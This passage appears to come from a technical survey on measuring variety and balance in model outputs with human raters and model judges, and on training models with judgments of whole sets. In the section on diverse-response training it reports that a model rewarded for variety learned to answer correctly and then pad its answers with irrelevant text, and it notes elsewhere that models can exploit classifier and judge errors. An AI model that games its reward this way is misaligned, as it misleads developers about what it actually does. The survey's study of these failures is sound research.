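Scoring is quick, and it works even for properties that nobody can define. But each rater has to invent a scale, and a rater who has just seen ten dull sets may give an ordinary one too high a score.

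Comparing two sets avoids much of this and also protects against one kind of shared bias. In the log-odds model, the reported share rises whenever the true share does, so raters who exaggerate small shares in both sets can still pick the set with more women. However, a comparison only ranks the sets, so a repetitive model can be rated more varied than a very repetitive one every time.

Counting first helped raters a great deal with sets of eight pictures. Having them classify each output does more to help, because they no longer have to remember or average anything. If they also record where each doctor works, a program can check whether all the women doctors work in hospitals, a pattern that raters could easily miss.

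Raters who see one output at a time can only answer the questions they are given, and they can't notice unexpected repetition across a set. It therefore makes sense to have a few people read whole sets first, to find out which attributes are worth asking about, and then have a larger panel classify the outputs.

### Correcting for misclassification

Classification errors distort counts of rare attributes more than the error rates suggest. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, each about one doctor, and 10% of the doctors are women. Raters recognize 90% of the women (sensitivity) and 95% of the men (specificity), so they find 90 of the 100 women and mistake 45 of the 900 men for women. They therefore report 135 women, or 13.5% instead of 10%.

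Researchers who know both rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085/0.85, or 10%. The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, and researchers now use it to correct the verdicts of model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also works out the direction of the error. With the rates in this example, raters overestimate any true share below one third and underestimate any above it.

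To apply the correction, researchers need outputs with known correct labels so they can measure raters' sensitivity and specificity. These calibration outputs can contain a different share of women than the model's stories, but raters must make mistakes at the same rates on both. Sensitivity and specificity must also add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, raters are equally likely to label a man or a woman as a woman, so their labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

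When an attribute is rare, most calibration outputs should lack it, because a small error in specificity affects many cases. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error implies that the best mix in this example is about six or seven men for each woman. They suggest starting with about ten outputs of each kind and using the results to choose the mix.

Correcting also adds noise, because it divides by a number below 1 and relies on estimated rates. When those rates come from 100 calibration stories of each kind, the typical error (root mean squared error) for a set of twenty stories is about 8.4 percentage points without the correction and 9.3 with it. For a total of 200 stories, the error is about 4.3 points without the correction and 3.7 with it. Researchers should therefore pool the labels from many sets and correct the total rather than each small set.

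Comparisons between models carry a further risk, because a judge's error rates can differ depending on which model's answers it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with model judges marking exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' scores, a biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

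The same could happen with human raters. Suppose two models both make 10% of their doctors women, but the second often uses names like Robin and no pronouns, so raters' specificity falls from 95% to 90%. Raters would report 18% women for the second model, and correcting that figure with raters' error rates on the first model would give 15%, so the models would appear to differ by five points when they don't differ at all. Each model needs its own calibration outputs, at least until researchers have shown that raters find both models' outputs equally easy to judge.

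Fiedler also tests an alternative that always uses separate calibration. People carefully label a small sample of the model's own outputs, and the method starts from the share in that sample. It then adjusts this share by a fraction of the difference between the judge's results for the large sample and for the small one. In simulations, this method worked better with poor judges than the 1978 formula did.

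### An error budget

A simple formula helps researchers decide whether to pay for more outputs, more raters or better questions. For one set of n outputs that k raters all see,

mean squared error ≈ p(1 − p)/n + b² + s²/k

where p is the model's true share, b is the raters' shared bias and s is the standard deviation of their individual errors. The three terms are sampling error, shared bias and rater noise. In the table, p is 50% and s is 10 percentage points.

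| Design | Sampling error | Shared bias | Rater noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, all seeing the same 8 outputs | 0.0313 | 0 | 0.0020 | 18 points |
| 50 raters, all seeing the same 8 outputs | 0.0313 | 0 | 0.0002 | 18 points |
| 5 raters, all seeing the same 32 outputs | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.0020 | 10 points |
| 5 raters, each seeing a different 8 outputs | 0.0063 | 0 | 0.0020 | 9 points |
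| The same, with a shared bias of 10 points | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 14 points |

In the first design, 94% of the mean squared error comes from sampling. Hiring another 45 raters barely helps, while showing everyone 32 outputs nearly halves the typical error. Giving each rater a different set of eight outputs reduces the error slightly further and takes no more of the raters' time than the first design. But if no two raters see the same outputs, researchers can't measure agreement, so some of the sets should overlap.

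When raters share a bias of 10 points, as in the last row, the typical error can't fall below 10 points, so the money is better spent on a clearer question or on calibration.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent draws and that raters err independently. It also assumes that b and s stay the same regardless of the set's contents or length, which is doubtful. Raters who overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones have a bias that depends on the share, and reading 32 stories is more tiring than reading eight. If researchers want to describe the set rather than the model, the first term disappears, and it becomes more worthwhile to pay for additional raters.

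### Graphs, grids and lists

Most raters see a set of texts as a list, which they have to scroll through and remember. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display called GROVE that merges the texts into a graph. Each output is a line running from left to right through its words. Where several outputs use the same word, or a similar one in a similar position, their lines pass through a single point, which is larger the more outputs it includes. The lines therefore bunch together where outputs repeat each other and spread out where they differ.

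In three experiments, people recruited online acted as game designers and judged short descriptions of invented monsters and places. Everyone used both the graph and a plain list.

| Task | People analysed | Accuracy with the graph, compared with the list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | 12 points higher | 3 to 21 points higher |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | 6 points lower | 2 to 10 points lower |
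| Answer questions about two sets of 20 outputs | 40 | 10 points lower | 4 to 16 points lower |

In the first experiment, participants had three minutes with each display to judge as many pairs of sets as they could. They took about 11 seconds less per pair with the graph, though the margin of error just includes no difference. In the other two experiments, they answered questions such as which name appeared most often, roughly what fraction of outputs mentioned a creature, or which of two prompts had produced a certain sentence. When comparing two prompts, they did worse with the graph on questions about names, phrases and percentages, so the graph seems poor for judging shares.

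Reif and colleagues give these differences as numbers but show absolute accuracy only in charts. The 12 points measure how much the graph helped, not how well people judge variety.

Even that gain is hard to interpret, because Reif and colleagues treated the higher-temperature set as the more diverse one. The two temperatures differed by only 0.1 on a scale from 0.1 to 1.0, so the lower-temperature set could easily be more varied by chance, and a participant who said so would be marked wrong. Temperature also affects wording more than ideas, as Tevet and Berant's tests suggested, and the graph is made of words. The experiment is good evidence that a graph helps people see differences in wording, but not that it would help them notice that twenty differently worded stories have the same plot.

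The analysis also left out people who ran out of time with one of the displays (11 of 47 in the first experiment and 18 of 44 in the second). The experiments also used texts that suited the graph. When Reif and colleagues tried the graph on stories about Seattle generated at a high temperature, it became an unreadable tangle.

In all three experiments, participants thought the graph was better for understanding the range of outputs, but in two of them they were more accurate with the list. A researcher who chooses a display by asking raters which they prefer could easily choose the one that leads to less accurate judgments.

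A less drastic option is to keep the full texts and mark what they share. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) gave 24 graduate students 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, with ten minutes to write down differences between the two models. One display was a list, and the other could arrange the responses in a grid and use the same colour for similar sentences that appeared in similar places in different responses. Students found more differences with the second display, but they also worked longer with it (9.7 minutes against 8.8), which may explain part of the gain. Several said that with the list they forgot what they had concluded about one model while scrolling to the other.

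The study counted the differences students wrote down, which doesn't show that those differences were real. In another task, choosing and editing one of nine emails, the special display had no reliable effect. Gero and colleagues suggest that people can read so few texts without help, although the task was also easier.

Gero and colleagues also watched people use the display for their own work. One journalist found that a prompt failed once in fifty responses, which would have mattered in the web application she was planning. A failure with a true rate of 2% appears at least once in fifty responses only 64% of the time, so she could easily have missed it.

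Showing many responses may also change what people think they are judging. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single answer to a question and, at other points in the same session, ten answers to it. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on participants' trust in the model, their workload or how human the model seemed. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that single answers lead to undue trust, which overstates its findings. In interviews, though, some participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the answers were correct. Raters who think this way may see a repetitive set as reliable and score it too highly, unless the question clearly asks only about variety.

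A program can also summarize the set for raters. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this with 15 blind or low-vision people, who can't check a description against the picture and usually have to take in text one line at a time. The program generated nine descriptions of a picture and showed where they agreed and disagreed. Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description, though this figure doesn't separate the benefit of the summary from that of having nine descriptions. Alnouri and colleagues' program detects the topics, styles and formatting in each response and draws a grid with a column for each response. The coloured part of a topic's row shows that topic's share. They illustrated the display with examples but didn't test whether it makes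 people more accurate.

All of these displays except the list rely on a program for part of the judgment. Raters have less to remember, but they all see the same mistakes. For example, if the program merges two sentences that mean different things, it biases every rater in the same way.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

Raters can also help measure variety without judging it, by looking for duplicates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, the sample size at which duplicates start to appear in a model's outputs shows roughly how many different outputs it can produce.

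The test has four steps:

1. Generate s outputs.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Ask people whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new outputs, to find out how often a batch of size s contains a duplicate.

If a model has N equally common outputs, a batch of s outputs contains no duplicates with probability about e^(−s²/2N). This probability is one half when N is about 0.7s², which Arora and Zhang round up to s².

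Two image generators trained on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced a duplicate in at least half of the test batches of about 400 faces, which suggests that each can produce no more than 160,000 different faces. A third generator needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million different faces. For another model's pictures of cars and frogs, batches of just 50 were enough.

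Raters only compare two outputs side by side and say whether they are the same, which people are good at. They don't have to remember a set, estimate a number or decide what "varied" means. If the program misses some duplicates, the test overestimates the model's variety, so the result is an upper limit.

The test can mislead if some outputs are much more common than others. A model that produces one picture 10% of the time will repeat it in 61% of batches of 20, even if all its other pictures are different. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday calculation assumes outputs are equally common. Even when they are not, the share of pairs that match estimates the chance that two random outputs are the same, and one divided by that chance is the effective number of kinds at order 2.

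This makes the method usable for stories. Suppose raters compare all 190 pairs in a set of twenty and find three pairs with the same plot. The estimate is 190/3, or about 63 plots. It is very rough, because a count of three is compatible with about 20 to 300 plots. Researchers would therefore need to pool several sets.

Raters also have to agree on what makes two outputs the same. Arora and Zhang found their test for duplicates hard to run on blurry faces, because people couldn't tell whether two of them matched. Raters comparing stories would have similar difficulty deciding what counts as the same plot. The test also proved useful for finding a fault the researchers weren't looking for. In a set of generated bedroom images, the closest matches were corrupted images with an identical pattern of noise, which made up about 5% of the output.

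### Drawing a distribution

Some error arises only when people turn an impression into a number. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. Some built a chart by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others stated summary numbers, such as the number on the 26th ball if all 100 were in numerical order.

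| Measure | Drawn chart | Stated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units on the 1–10 scale | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Rise in the answer when the right answer rises by 1 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Change in the average answer when the order of the numbers changed | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Both groups had seen the same numbers, so memory can't explain the difference. The third row suggests that part of people's tendency to give middling answers arises when they report what they remember.

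Confusion about the question also contributed to the errors. About 60% of the people who stated numbers gave impossible answers, such as a smaller value for the 50th ball than for the 26th. After Goldstein and Rothschild excluded these people, individual errors were still 26% larger than with the chart, but the two groups' averages were equally accurate. A clear question might therefore improve a panel's average as much as a chart does.

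Raters could report the occupations of the people in twenty biographies by placing twenty counters in boxes labelled by occupation. The counters have to add up to twenty, which rules out some careless answers. But the researcher has to supply the boxes, and a long list would remind raters of occupations they hadn't noticed and suggest ones that weren't there. The interface matters too. In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan (2023) tested several, and one that let people click and drag was the fastest and most accurate.

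Drawing helps people report what they have seen, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about chance. Urminsky found in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events* that people overestimate how often extreme results occur, such as very many heads in ten coin flips, however they give their answers. If a rater needs to know how unusual a 7–1 split would be for a fair model, a program should calculate it.

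### Calibrating raters with golden sets

When raters estimate a share at a glance or from memory, researchers can fit the log-odds model to the raters' answers about golden sets. They convert the true and reported shares to log-odds and fit a straight line that predicts the reported values from the true ones. The slope is γ. The line's height at a true share of 50% is (1 − γ) times the log-odds of p0, the share that raters report correctly.

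Suppose raters report a true 50% as 55% on average, and a true 10% as 20%. In log-odds, the true values are 0 and −2.20, and the reports are 0.20 and −1.39. The slope is (0.20 + 1.39)/2.20, or 0.72, and p0 is about 67%. The same raters then report 30% for a set of unknown composition. To correct this, the researchers take its log-odds, −0.85, subtract 0.20 and divide by 0.72. The result is −1.45, which is a share of 19%. (A real calibration should use at least five or six different shares, since two points can't show whether the line fits.)

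Dividing by the slope corrects the bias but also enlarges random errors. With a slope of 0.72, errors in the log-odds grow by about 40%. With a slope of 0.2, they grow fivefold, and the corrected answers are nearly useless. Reports of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so researchers have to average over raters first or replace these answers with slightly less extreme values.

Golden sets should resemble the real sets. They should also include both small and large shares, because the dot experiments found carry-over. Raters who recognize a test may start counting. A rater who counts accurately has a slope of 1, so correcting that rater's answers with the panel's slope of 0.72 would make right answers wrong.

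The best golden sets are made from the model's own outputs, which people label carefully and then group into sets with different shares of each label. Researchers can hide these among the ordinary sets, in the same layout. The method suits shares better than variety, because an answer key for variety requires choosing a definition first. For balance, researchers should calibrate the estimated share, then calculate its distance from the target.

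### A worked protocol

If a developer wants to know whether half the doctors an image model draws are women, raters can classify every picture instead of estimating the share.

1. Write down the target, 50% women, before anyone sees the pictures.
2. Generate 200 pictures from one prompt at fixed settings, and keep all of them. This is just over the 194 needed to tell 50% from 60%.
3. Generate more pictures from the same prompt until there are 40 golden pictures of women and 40 of men. Three people label these without a time limit and discuss any disagreements. Dropping the hard cases would make raters look more accurate than they are.
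4. Shuffle all 280 pictures into 35 sets of eight. Ten raters see seven sets each, so two raters see every picture.
5. Give raters this instruction: "Each picture shows a doctor. Select every picture in which the doctor is a woman. If you can't tell, mark the picture 'can't tell'." The instruction doesn't mention balance or bias.
6. Ask a third rater to decide wherever the first two disagree, including on the golden pictures.

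At the pace of the annotators in the study by Albuquerque and colleagues, each rater would need about two minutes.

Suppose the final labels show women in 72 of the 200 pictures, or 36%, and are correct for 38 of the 40 golden pictures of women and 39 of the 40 of men. Sensitivity is then 95% and specificity 97.5%. The corrected share is (0.36 + 0.975 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.975 − 1), still about 36%, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel at this share. The 95% interval, including the uncertainty from the golden pictures, runs from about 28% to 45%. The model therefore draws too few women to meet the 50% target, but its share is compatible with the 39% of US doctors who are women.

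Several checks could change this conclusion. If ten pictures remain "can't tell", the developer should calculate the share with all ten counted as women and again with all ten counted as men. The two results will differ by about five points. Comparing raters' accuracy on golden pictures in their first and last sets will show whether they got tired or careless. If they often misclassify golden pictures, larger pictures or a clearer instruction will help more than the correction. A second model needs its own 80 golden pictures, in case its doctors are harder to classify. The developer should also repeat the test with other prompts, because a model that draws too few women for "a doctor" may do something quite different for "a surgeon at work".

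## Using judgments of sets to train a model

A developer who finds that an image model draws women in only 36% of its pictures of doctors may want to train it to draw women more often. Training on ratings of single pictures won't achieve this if raters like pictures of men and women equally well. Training on judgments of whole sets could, but the usual training methods need to be changed to use such judgments.

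### From two responses to two groups

Direct preference optimization, which the first section introduced, compares a preferred response with a rejected one. It gives each response y the score

s(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the response's current probability, π₀(y) is its probability before training, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training then tries to reduce this loss for each pair:

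loss = −ln σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Before training, both scores are 0, so σ is one half and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the scores differ by ln 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, first posted in 2024, Wang and colleagues replaced each response with a group of responses to the same prompt:

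loss = −ln σ(average s in the preferred group − average s in the rejected group)

Averaging keeps group size from affecting the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested a squared-error version, which pushes the gap between the two averages toward a fixed value instead of making it ever larger.

Suppose the preferred group has four pictures of women and four of men, and the rejected group has one of a woman and seven of men. Training makes every picture in the preferred group more likely and every picture in the rejected group less likely, all by the same amount. Four pictures of women become more likely and one becomes less likely, while four pictures of men become more likely and seven become less likely. Women therefore become more likely overall, without anyone having to judge one picture better than another.

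However, because a group's score is just the average of its members' scores, this method can't score an even mixture above all others. In the example, the loss keeps falling as women become more likely, even after they pass half of the pictures. If every training pair looked like this one, nothing in the loss would stop training at an even split. The developer would also need pairs in which the rejected group has too many women, or an extra term that keeps the model close to the preferred groups. Wang and colleagues added such a term when training a model to pick random numbers, because without it the model tended to pick numbers outside the requested range.

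### Groups that no human labelled

No person compared the groups in these experiments. Wang and colleagues knew which group to prefer because of how they had made it.

| Task | Preferred group | Rejected group |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a random number | Numbers spread evenly over the range | Numbers spread unevenly |
| Draw a person with a given occupation | Six pictures of varied gender and race | Pictures from the original model |
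| Write fiction | Llama 3 stories in five assigned genres | Llama 2 stories with no assigned genre |

On the number task, the group version produced a more even spread than the single-response version for 80% of test prompts, and the squared-error version did so for 95%.

On the picture task, Wang and colleagues measured the chance that two randomly chosen pictures show different genders, which can't exceed 0.5. Training on comparisons between groups of six pictures raised it from 0.110 to 0.353, or roughly from a 94–6 split to a 77–23 split. With one picture per group, it rose to 0.283. Training on the preferred pictures alone, with no comparisons, raised it to 0.318. Balanced examples therefore account for about 85% of the gain, for both gender and race.

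Training on groups of responses also spread the fiction more evenly across genres than training on single responses did, according to GPT-4o, which identified the genres. The preferred stories came from a newer model than the rejected ones, so the preferred and rejected groups differed in more than variety.

In another experiment, on general quality, Wang and colleagues normally labeled the group from the larger of two models as the better one. Training on groups worked better than training on single responses with these labels, but it had no advantage when GPT-4o chose the better group. A larger model's response isn't always better than a smaller model's, though the average of several usually is. Some of the benefit of comparing groups may therefore come from averaging out wrong labels, which has nothing to do with balance or variety.

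### Computing variety instead of asking about it

Developers can also train for variety without asking anyone to judge a set. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the ordinary loss and changed how they choose the pairs:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the responses with scores near the top in one pool and those with scores near the bottom in another.
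3. Take the most unusual response in the top pool as the preferred one, and the most ordinary response in the bottom pool as the rejected one.

A response counts as unusual if the model rarely produces it, if it contains rare words, or if a language model picks it out as the most different. The developer chooses which of these criteria to use.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. After training with the rare-word criterion, the share of distinct names, cities and occupations was up to 30% higher than in the original model and up to 46% higher than after ordinary preference training. But a model could satisfy this criterion by giving everyone a different name and still make them all women.

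In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used human judgments, but only of pairs of responses. They trained a classifier on pairs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled "same" or "different" for NoveltyBench. Their method, Darling, rewards each response by multiplying its quality score by the fraction of the other responses in its group that the classifier classifies as different from it.

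| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Different responses out of ten | Win rate on a test of quality |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Darling scored better on both measures. However, the counts of different responses come from NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier trained on the same human labels as Darling's. NoveltyBench's classifier matched human judgments on only 79 of 100 test pairs, and a model could also score well by learning to exploit mistakes that both classifiers make.

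Training a model on a poor measure of variety can fail to make its responses more varied. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarded the average distance between travel recommendations, the model mostly recommended two cities, because two widely separated clusters are enough to make the average distance large. They got a wider range of cities by rewarding a determinant, which is close to zero when responses form tight clusters. On reasoning problems, though, a model rewarded for both correctness and variety learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses seem more varied.

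*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) rewards each response for its distance from the centre of its group, but gives no variety reward when all the responses in the group are too similar. The model therefore gets no signal to vary its responses from the most repetitive groups.

### Training towards a target share

For balance, a developer can set the target share directly and classify each output. Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman described this approach, called distributional control, in a 2021 paper. The method finds the distribution closest to the original model's that meets the target, then trains the model to match it.

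For a single yes-or-no attribute, the solution is to multiply the probability of each output that has the attribute by t/p and that of every other output by (1 − t)/(1 − p), where p is the current share of outputs with the attribute and t is the target share. Going from 20% women to 50%, for example, multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by 2.5 and of a man by 0.625. The relative probabilities of different biographies of women stay the same, so training toward this target doesn't reward writing about the same woman repeatedly.

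*HoloFair* (2026) uses the same division of labour for images. A program classifies every image in a group and counts the images in each category. Each image's reward depends on the count for its category and is zero when the categories are balanced.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward coverage, meaning how many target categories appear in a set. If category d makes up a share q_d of a model's pictures, a set of k pictures contains on average

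Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

of the categories. With k = 1, this is always 1, whatever the shares, so rewarding single pictures in this way can't favour balance. With two pictures and two categories, it is 1.32 for an 80–20 split and 1.5 for an even split. Equal shares are best for any k above 1 if all the categories have the same weight.

Onoda and colleagues used a classifier to score perceived race and gender during training, then tested the results with that classifier and two others. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose by 0.22 to 0.36. The two other classifiers were a useful safeguard because a model can learn to exploit one classifier's mistakes.

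### When raters misperceive the target

Errors in measuring a share also change where training stops. Suppose a developer wants 10% of the people in an image model's pictures to use a wheelchair. The model starts with almost none, and the developer trains it until raters report 10%. The raters judge large sets at a glance, and their reports follow the log-odds model with γ = 0.6 and p0 = 50%. They report 10% when

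0.6 × Lo(true) = Lo(10%) = −2.197

The true log-odds are then −3.66, a share of about 2.5%, which is a quarter of what the developer intended. At that share, 60% of sets of twenty pictures with one person each would have no wheelchair user, compared with 12% at the intended share.

| Share at which raters' reports meet the target | True share if γ = 0.8, p0 = 50% | True share if γ = 0.6, p0 = 50% | True share if γ = 0.8, p0 = 60% |
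|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 14% | 19% |
| 39% | 36% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 47% |

At a target of 50%, the distortion does no harm as long as p0 is also 50%, because raters still recognize an even split.

More raters would only bring the result closer to 2.5%. Comparisons don't solve the problem either, although they work well when the question is which set has more of something. Two wheelchair users in twenty look like 21% to raters, and one in twenty looks like 15%. Raters asked which set is closer to 10% will therefore choose the set with one, even though the set with two is exactly 10%.

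If the developer knows γ and p0, they can correct for this by training until raters report 21%. But those values may change as the model's pictures change, so the developer has to keep checking them against golden sets made from new pictures.

Classifying each picture doesn't completely remove the problem. If classification has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the developer doesn't correct for misclassification, training that stops when the observed share is 10% gives a true share of only 5.9%. Stopping at an observed share of 50% gives a true share of 53%.

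### When raters prefer even or polished sets

Some raters prefer sets that are more even than chance would make them. Suppose a model draws eight pictures independently, and raters reward only sets with four women and four men. Such sets are most common when the model's share of women is 50%, so training will move the model towards that share. This is harmless if 50% is the target. But once the model gets there, only luck determines which sets earn the reward, so further training adds noise.

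If the target is 25% women, a correct model's most likely result in a set of eight is two women. Raters who think two is too few and reward sets with three will train the model towards 37.5%, the share that makes a set with three women most likely.

A model that writes several outputs in one response can adapt even more closely to what raters like. If someone asks for twenty coin flips and raters reward sequences without long streaks, the model can learn to switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, the rate that looks most random to people. A fair coin switches 50% of the time on average.

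If raters mark down variety when quality drops, training on their answers about variety could make the model less varied. Suppose 2% of a model's stories are incoherent when it uses its usual plot, and 10% are when it uses a less common one. If raters call a set of eight stories less varied whenever it contains an incoherent one, they will mark down 15% of sets that use only the usual plot and 57% of sets that use only uncommon plots.

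The reward should still depend partly on quality, since rewarding variety alone can encourage nonsense. Darling multiplies quality by variety for this reason. But if the variety score already includes a penalty for poor quality, multiplying it by quality counts quality twice. Measuring the two separately is better because the developer can then decide how much each one matters.

### One verdict on sixteen outputs

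Even an accurate comparison of two sets of eight outputs gives little information about which of the sixteen to change. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose both sets come from a model that draws women half the time, and half of its pictures happen to have a blue background. A rater always chooses the set with more women. On average, the two sets differ by 1.6 in the number of women and by 1.6 in the number of blue backgrounds. Multi-sample training rewards every picture in the chosen set equally, so a single verdict changes how often the model draws blue backgrounds about as much as how often it draws women.

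With more verdicts, the effect on the background averages out, because the chosen set is as likely to have fewer blue backgrounds as more. After 100 verdicts, the chosen sets will still have 1.6 more women on average, while the average difference in blue backgrounds will typically be only about 0.2. But raters must look at 1,600 pictures to give those verdicts. If they had labelled the gender in each picture instead, the developer would know which pictures to make more likely.

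*CASI* (2026), which trains models to write several search queries at once, points out that a set's score measures only how that set performed. Scoring more sets doesn't show how a given set would have performed without one of its members.

A program can measure each output's contribution to a set by removing one output at a time. *SetPO* (2026) measures how much the set's diversity falls when each output is left out, so outputs that resemble the others get less credit. Onoda and colleagues give a picture credit for a category only if it is the set's best example of that category, and the credit equals its lead over the next best. Chen and colleagues also leave out one response at a time, because giving every response in a group the same variety reward made training too noisy.

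Human raters can't realistically judge sets of eight again with each output removed in turn, since two sets would require sixteen more judgments. But they could sort the outputs into kinds once, and a program could count the kinds that remain when each output is removed. If five of eight stories share a plot and the other three each have their own, removing one of the five still leaves four plots, but removing one of the other three leaves only three plots. The program can therefore give credit to the three unusual stories without asking raters anything else.

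*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort a model's answers to a mathematics problem by strategy. A program then forms many smaller sets from the same answers. For example, sorting eight answers once is enough to score all 70 possible sets of four. Each set's score is its average correctness multiplied by its ratio of different strategies to answers. An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

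Orney and colleagues reject the leave-one-out approach because they want the members of a set to share credit. A wrong answer that uses a new strategy can still earn a positive reward if the other answers in its sets are correct. Their method increased the share of test problems the model could solve within several attempts by up to 20%.

### Language models as judges of sets

Training can require thousands of judgments of sets. A language model can make them, but its choices can depend heavily on the order in which the sets appear. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* reports that GPT-4o, when asked which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, chose the second set 87.0% of the time, although the order was random. If each position holds the more diverse set half the time, a model that chooses the second set this often can be right at most 63% of the time.

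The researchers then switched to having GPT-4o score each set from 1 to 5, after showing it eight example pairs on which human annotators had agreed closely. They averaged five scores for each set and treated the set with the higher average as GPT-4o's choice. They also asked five linguistically trained people to choose the more diverse set in 70 pairs, and GPT-4o's choices agreed with theirs 80.6% of the time on average. These pairs contained only well-written sets, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4o judges poorly written ones.

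Order can affect other kinds of judgment too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the strongest order effects when models judged a whole list of responses directly. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented each set of six responses in three random orders to try to reduce this problem. Measured this way, their training method increased the diversity of creative writing by 5.8%.

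Several training papers rely on model judges. Lanchantin and colleagues offer one as a way to choose the most and least unusual responses. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to evaluate diversity after training, and report that its evaluations were consistent with people's in a small study. Orney and colleagues use a judge during training.

Training a model is the riskiest use of these judgments, because it encourages the model to produce whatever the judge overrates. Orney and colleagues report that the number of strategies among correct answers rose steadily during training, but they counted the strategies using a judge from the same family as the model they trained. The increase in solved problems is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the judge distinguishes strategies.

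### Checking a judge against people

Agreement of 80.6% may be close to the highest possible figure, because the five people's agreement with each other was only 0.45 (Fleiss' kappa; see the first section). If they chose each of the two sets about equally often, two of them would have agreed on roughly 73% of pairs. Even a judge that always gave the answer most people like them would give could agree with an individual at most about 84% of the time.

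GPT-4o therefore seems to have imitated the panel well, but this doesn't show that the panel was right. If the panel and GPT-4o both mistake poor writing for low variety, they will agree closely and still be wrong. It is circular to validate a judge against human ratings of uncertain accuracy and then use the judge to replace those ratings.

The way researchers calculate agreement can also make a model judge look more reliable than it is. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. On the diversity measures, the judge agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other. But the researchers compared the annotators with one another and the judge with the annotators' combined answer, in which individual errors partly cancel out. A fairer test would compare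 both the judge and one annotator with the combined answer of the remaining annotators.

Sets of known composition avoid much of the circularity, because the right answer comes from how someone made the set. The commonsense study created sets that could be used this way. It started with four different sentences and replaced some with paraphrases of the others, which gave sets with four, three or two different meanings. A good judge should rank the sets with more meanings as more varied, even if a panel of raters disagrees.

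The answer key still depends on a definition of variety. Two of the study's sets each contain four sentences that express two meanings, split evenly in the first set and three to one in the second. The Vendi score was slightly higher for the first set, at 1.60 against 1.55. A measure based on each sentence's distance from its nearest neighbour was much higher for the second, at 9.5 against 3.1, because every sentence in the first set has a close paraphrase. A test of a judge should leave out such pairs unless the developer has decided whether evenness counts towards variety.

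Paraphrases are also easier to spot than two stories that share a plot but have different characters and settings. A judge could pass the paraphrase test but miss the repetition that matters to users. After training, the model may produce kinds of repetition that were rare when the developer checked the judge, so the developer needs to make new test sets from the model's latest outputs.
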